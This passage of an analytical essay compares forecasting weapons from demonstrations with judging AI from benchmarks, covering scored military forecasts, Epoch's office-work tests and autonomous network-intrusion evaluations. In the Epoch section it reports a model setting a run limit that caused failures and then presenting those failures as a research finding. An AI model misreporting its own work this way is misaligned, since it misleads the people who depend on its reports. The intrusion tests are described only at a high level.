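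The integration column separates failures from successes most neatly, but it is the weakest evidence. A weapon that works must have parts and people that work together, so a successful weapon will almost always be marked "solved". The doctrine column has much the same weakness. Countermeasures and unreliability are more informative, because successful weapons faced both. Neither is enough to make a weapon fail when its users can accept losing a large share of what they launch.

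Six successes are too few to support a general rule. All six solved or avoided the sensing problem, but even if they were a random sample, up to 39 per cent of successful weapons could lack that feature. The sample is also not random, since historians remember weapons that did something striking. The cases can refute a claim that some cause always leads to failure, as the Lightning Bug does for unreliability, but they can't show how often each cause is to blame.

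## What the record says about forecasting from demonstrations

Historians usually know how a weapon turned out before they decide to write about it. Forecasts avoid part of this problem because they were published before anyone knew the outcome. But few researchers have checked the accuracy of old military forecasts, and those who have did not all measure the same thing.

### Eighty-one predictions for 2020

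Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 that several American authors made in the 1990s. The predictions came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti left out predictions that were too vague to score and removed caveats from the rest, so a claim that a weapon might be possible if research went well became a claim that it would exist by 2020.

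Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). A system scored 1 if it had passed its qualifying tests, gone on sale, or entered even experimental use in any technologically advanced country. The average score was 0.76.

Predictions about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The best category was sensing, at 0.95, and the worst was weapons fired at targets in direct view, at 0.50. An earlier study by Albright, which Kott and Perconti cite, found a similar split in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications came true, compared with less than half of the rest. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

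The Army scientists scored sensing by whether a sensor existed, so their score seems at odds with the histories of the Snark and the Patriot. Sensing was a main weakness of both weapons, even though the Patriot had a radar in 2003.

The score of 0.76 is hard to judge because nobody has calculated what a forecaster who made little effort would have scored. One prediction was that an unmanned aircraft would carry a laser designator, but the Army had already planned this for Aquila in 1979. Some of the other predictions contradicted each other. O'Hanlon expected no electromagnetic guns on any ground or air platform, while the novelist put one on a gunship.

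Kott and Perconti acknowledge a larger gap. They graded only the predictions in their five sources, so an important technology that all five missed could not lower the score.

### O'Hanlon marks his own predictions

O'Hanlon's book, published in 2000, sorted 29 military technologies by how much they would improve by 2020. "Moderate" meant gains of up to a couple of tens of per cent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 per cent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they had not been able to attempt before. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, went through the list again and revised his grades:

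| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | His verdict in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revolutionary | 2 | Both stood |
| High | 8 | 7 lowered to moderate, 1 raised to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 stood, 2 raised to high |

O'Hanlon judged 19 of his 29 forecasts correct. Someone who had forecast "moderate" change for all 29 technologies would have got 24 right, but would have missed computer hardware, computer software and robotics, which changed the most. The number of correct forecasts is therefore a poor guide to a forecaster's value. None of O'Hanlon's eight "high" forecasts was correct. He correctly expected computers to change more than ship hulls, but had little success with the technologies in between.

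O'Hanlon thinks his worst errors were being too cautious about robotics and about cybersecurity. He expected computers to get much better, but did not foresee how far small, cheap ones would improve drones or how vulnerable they would make the forces that relied on them. He suspects this vulnerability was the most important change. He concludes that the hardest things to foresee were combinations of technologies and how military organisations would respond to them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American forces had urgent reasons to arm drones, which nobody could have predicted in the 1990s by studying engines or sensors.

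O'Hanlon did better when physics set a limit. He was right to doubt the claim, made by some enthusiasts in the 1990s, that new sensors would make the oceans transparent. He pointed out that electromagnetic radiation penetrates at most 100 to 200 metres of water and that sonar was largely mature.

Even his review has dated. In 2018 he described drones as important but confined to niches, and argued that they had generally not displaced older systems. Within a few years, small drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine. Those casualties fell outside the period he was reviewing, and he did warn that the next two decades might bring more change than the last two.

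### What is hardest to predict?

Forecasters seem to be best at predicting what engineers will build, less good at predicting when, and worst at predicting what difference it will make. Only part of this ranking is based on scored forecasts.

Kott and Perconti chose not to score impact, because nobody can observe a weapon's impact without a sizable war. Six of the eight scientists who scored the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned gave it full marks, though no army in 2018 depended on unmanned tanks.

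On timing, they cite a much stricter study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as right only if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length, or six years either way for a forecast made 20 years ahead. Only 14 per cent of forecasts made more than ten years ahead passed. These were different forecasts, mostly about civilian technology, so the gap between 14 and 76 per cent is only a rough sign of how much harder dates are to predict. The weapons record is consistent with this difficulty. Jack Northrop promised the Snark in two and a half years, and it took about fourteen.

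The evidence on forecasts of a weapon's impact is limited to individual cases. German leaders expected V-1s to force Britain to surrender, which they did not, although industry did produce them by the thousand as those leaders had predicted. Many such promises came from sponsors seeking money, so they are poor evidence of what a disinterested forecaster would have said.

Disinterested experts have also erred badly in the other direction. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles would be impossible for many years and that he wanted the public to stop thinking about it. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and the United States flew its Atlas missile that December.

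Bush's reasoning was sound for the heavy atomic bombs and inaccurate rockets he knew, but the lighter and more powerful hydrogen bomb removed both objections. He made the same kind of mistake as O'Hanlon, judging one technology when another was about to change what it needed to do. Twelve years may count as "many", but his advice to ignore the idea altogether was still bad.

Mistakes like Bush's are easy to overlook because wrongly dismissing a weapon may leave only a few lines of testimony, while a failed weapons programme leaves contracts, wreckage and audits. A reader who knows only the history of failed weapons will probably become too sceptical.

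### A procedure for reading a demonstration

The earlier cases suggest a procedure for someone who has just watched a successful demonstration:

1. List the stages that the demonstration left out, such as a launch without a pilot, bad weather, enemy fire or repairs by ordinary soldiers.
2. Look for evidence on each of those stages from other sources. Where there is none, use a wide range of probabilities instead of assuming success.
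3. Work out who will want the system to fail and how soon they could respond.
4. Compare the system with the best alternative that will be available when it is ready, which may be years after the demonstration.
5. Count how many times users will be able to change the system after seeing it fail, before the result matters.

The TDR-1 assault drone makes a good trial. Suppose an officer had applied these steps at the end of the 1942 tests, when operators had completed 47 of 50 runs. The tests had covered steering and television. They had not covered mechanical reliability in the field, anti-aircraft fire, or hitting a target under combat conditions. With almost no evidence on these, the officer might have guessed that 80 to 95 per cent of drones would reach the area, that 50 to 90 per cent of those would survive, and that between half and 94 per cent of the survivors (the rate in the tests)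 would hit. Since the chances of successive stages multiply,

lowest: 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.20

highest: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.80

The actual success rate in 1944 was 39 per cent. The estimated range includes it, but a range that wide would include almost any result, and it is easy to choose sensible guesses when you know the answer. The estimate does show that the Navy most needed combat results. Thirty combat launches with twelve successes would have narrowed the range to roughly 25 to 60 per cent before anyone ordered hundreds of drones.

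The officer would have learned more from the other steps. Japan could try to jam the drone, as the British had jammed the radio beams that guided German bombers in 1940. The Navy planned no combat use before mass production, so it would have few chances to correct the design. Above all, the Navy wanted the drone because it was short of aircraft carriers, and American shipyards already had at least five large ones under construction. The officer could not have known how well those carriers would do, but could have seen that the shortage might end before the drones arrived. The officer could fairly have forecast that the TDR-1 would often work but might not be needed.

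Fido, the American homing torpedo, is a useful contrast. In the spring of 1943 the main untested stage was an attack by an ordinary aircrew on a real German submarine. The torpedo's task was simple because the crew would already have identified the target. Allied analysts had been counting attacks for two years and knew that the alternative, the depth charge, usually failed.

Countermeasures were the obvious threat to the Fido torpedo, but German captains could use them only once they learned that it existed. The procedure would therefore have predicted a real improvement over depth charges for as long as the Navy kept the secret, and Fido did sink submarines about twice as often as depth charges did.

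The number of revisions does not distinguish these two weapons, because users had little chance to change either one. Fido succeeded anyway because it had a narrow task and a poor competitor. Two cases whose outcomes are already known are also not a test of the procedure. To test it, several people would have to apply it to current weapons programmes, publish the results and wait to see how the programmes turn out.

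### Artificial intelligence: from the test to the job

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question, because they usually demonstrate new models with benchmarks, sets of tasks that are quick to grade. A few researchers have measured what happens when people or models move from such tests to practical work.

In biology, the two kinds of result differed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices answered questions and wrote code on a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. In one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The models made no clear difference to long written answers about virology.

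*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had very little experience, averaging less than 5 on a 30-point scale. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Bench work involves pipetting and keeping cells alive, and someone with a correct written answer may still fail at either.

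The contrast is suggestive, but the two studies used different people and tasks. With about 76 people in each group, the laboratory trial was also too small to rule out a useful gain. Chance could hide an improvement of some 16 percentage points on a task that half the participants completed. The models dated from mid-2025, so they were much weaker than those of December 2026.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the standards Epoch sets for employees (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Supervisors would still have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit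 so low that 22 per cent of runs could not produce an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch had also dropped an easier task from the set, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Staff now partly automate that task.

The next round came less than a month later. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, as before, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead, a gap that does not appear on Epoch's index of benchmarks, where the two are roughly level. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points in a few weeks while OpenAI's did not improve.

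### A network without defenders

Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of these networks so far. Security specialists had reviewed the design, and the builders had not planted a way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

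Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, which is still very high. However, the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error had given it extra access at the start, and no security team was watching.

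Leaving out defenders resembles leaving out gunfire in the 1942 drone tests, but it may have mattered less. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two exercises in which an American government agency attacked real organisations with their permission. The attackers gained control of a large part of each network, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion. Two organisations are far too few to give a detection rate, but they show that a forecaster can't assume a real network has alert people guarding it.

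An attacker also loses very little from a failed attempt. If defenders stopped 90 per cent of independent attempts, an attacker who made ten would still have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through. In practice, an alarm on the first attempt would make the next nine harder.

The testers had underestimated the models. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer".

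### Forecasters who expected too little

Most people who published forecasts about AI over the past 18 months underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the predictions of several groups with what happened. The public and the "superforecasters", who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader could have forecast well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

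| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
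| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Todd chose which forecasts to review, but the list includes several of Todd's own misses, so the selection does not look self-serving. The errors get smaller further down the table, with forecasters furthest off on tests, closer on revenue and use at work, and about right on the whole economy. So they underestimated what the models could do, but there was still a gap between test results and wider effects.

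Mathematics is the strongest case against distrusting demonstrations. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, partly in the belief that solving test problems with known answers might be very different from having new ideas. The weapons record gives grounds for this kind of doubt about an untested stage, but here the doubt, though reasonable, was wrong.

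Anthropic's figures on its own programmers also come from work rather than tests. In an October 2026 securities filing, summarised by the news site Infobae, the company reported that Claude had written over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The figures are probably accurate, because a company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors, but Anthropic also sells Claude and chose what to measure. Forty-five times as much code does not mean 45 times as much useful software. Engineers still direct and review the work, so they can catch some of the errors that made Epoch's staff reject whole tasks. Even so, this is heavy everyday use by people who would notice if Claude did not work.

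### Where the comparison with weapons holds

These results are easier to reconcile if the uses of AI are taken separately. The table compares five of them with missile defence:

| Use | Opponent who adapts | When users learn of a failure | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | None | When someone checks the proof | Far ahead of forecasts |
| Writing software | Usually none | Often within minutes | Over 90% of Anthropic's code |
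| Epoch's office work | None | When a colleague reviews it | Up to 82% of the standard, no task fully met |
| Laboratory biology by novices | None | Often after days | No significant gain from mid-2025 models |
| Breaking into networks | Yes, but absent from the test | Within hours | 12 successes in 12 |
| Patriot missile defence, 2003 | Yes | Only in war or a realistic exercise | All nine missiles engaged, two friendly aircraft shot down |

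The weapons record is most relevant where somebody is trying to make the system fail, which is not the case when AI solves a mathematical problem. Network defenders can change passwords, disconnect machines and use AI themselves, so the institute's result may come to overstate or understate what AI can do. The same applies to AI that detects fraud or guides a drone.

Physical work also presents the old difficulties, even without an enemy jamming signals. The novice biologists got no measurable benefit from models that would probably have helped them in a written test. Cells take days to grow, and equipment has to be delivered. Stronger models may give clearer instructions, but they can't shorten those delays much unless someone also automates the laboratory.

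Rare use is a separate problem because it leaves faults undiscovered. Patriot's clock error, for example, did no visible harm until batteries ran for many hours in a war. An AI system that runs a power grid in emergencies could have the same problem, however quickly its developers write code, because the emergencies that would expose its faults seldom happen.

### Where it breaks down

Most AI systems fail in front of their users many times a day, and developers can replace the software without building anything. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system fails 80 per cent of the time and each revision removes a tenth of the remaining failures. After *n* revisions,

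share still failing = 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ

After three revisions, about what a missile programme might manage in three years, the system still fails 58 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent after a year of weekly revisions. Real progress is less smooth, because the last failures are usually the hardest to remove and a revision can introduce new ones. An opponent who also revises every week could cancel much of the gain. But without an opponent, a model's failure today is weak evidence of how it will perform next year.

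Evidence also goes out of date sooner when developers revise a system quickly. The Air Force spent years launching much the same Snark, so a test in 1958 was still informative in 1960. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models appeared in February 2026, after developers had replaced those models. Its result is still good evidence that a test score can overstate how much a model helps in practice, but it is weak evidence of how much current models help.

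General ability changes the forecast more than speed does. A flying bomb could do only one thing, so its demonstration showed the best case for that task, and any stage the demonstration left out could only lower the estimate. A language model can attempt thousands of tasks that its developers never tried, and users will keep whatever works. Epoch's staff could give AI the basic charts and keep the harder design work, but the Army could not use only the working parts of an Aquila and have a soldier do the rest. People can also fix an AI's mistakes partway through a job, so one bad stage need not ruin the result the way a stalled engine ruins a flight.

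For a general system, then, a forecaster has to list untested uses as well as stages. O'Hanlon's worst misses came from uses and combinations that were not on his list of 29 technologies, and Bush's came from a bomb that did not yet exist. Nobody can reliably write such a list in advance. Forecasters can partly make up for this by watching what early users do with a system unprompted and how much of their own money they spend on it, which is perhaps why revenue surprised them less than FrontierMath did.
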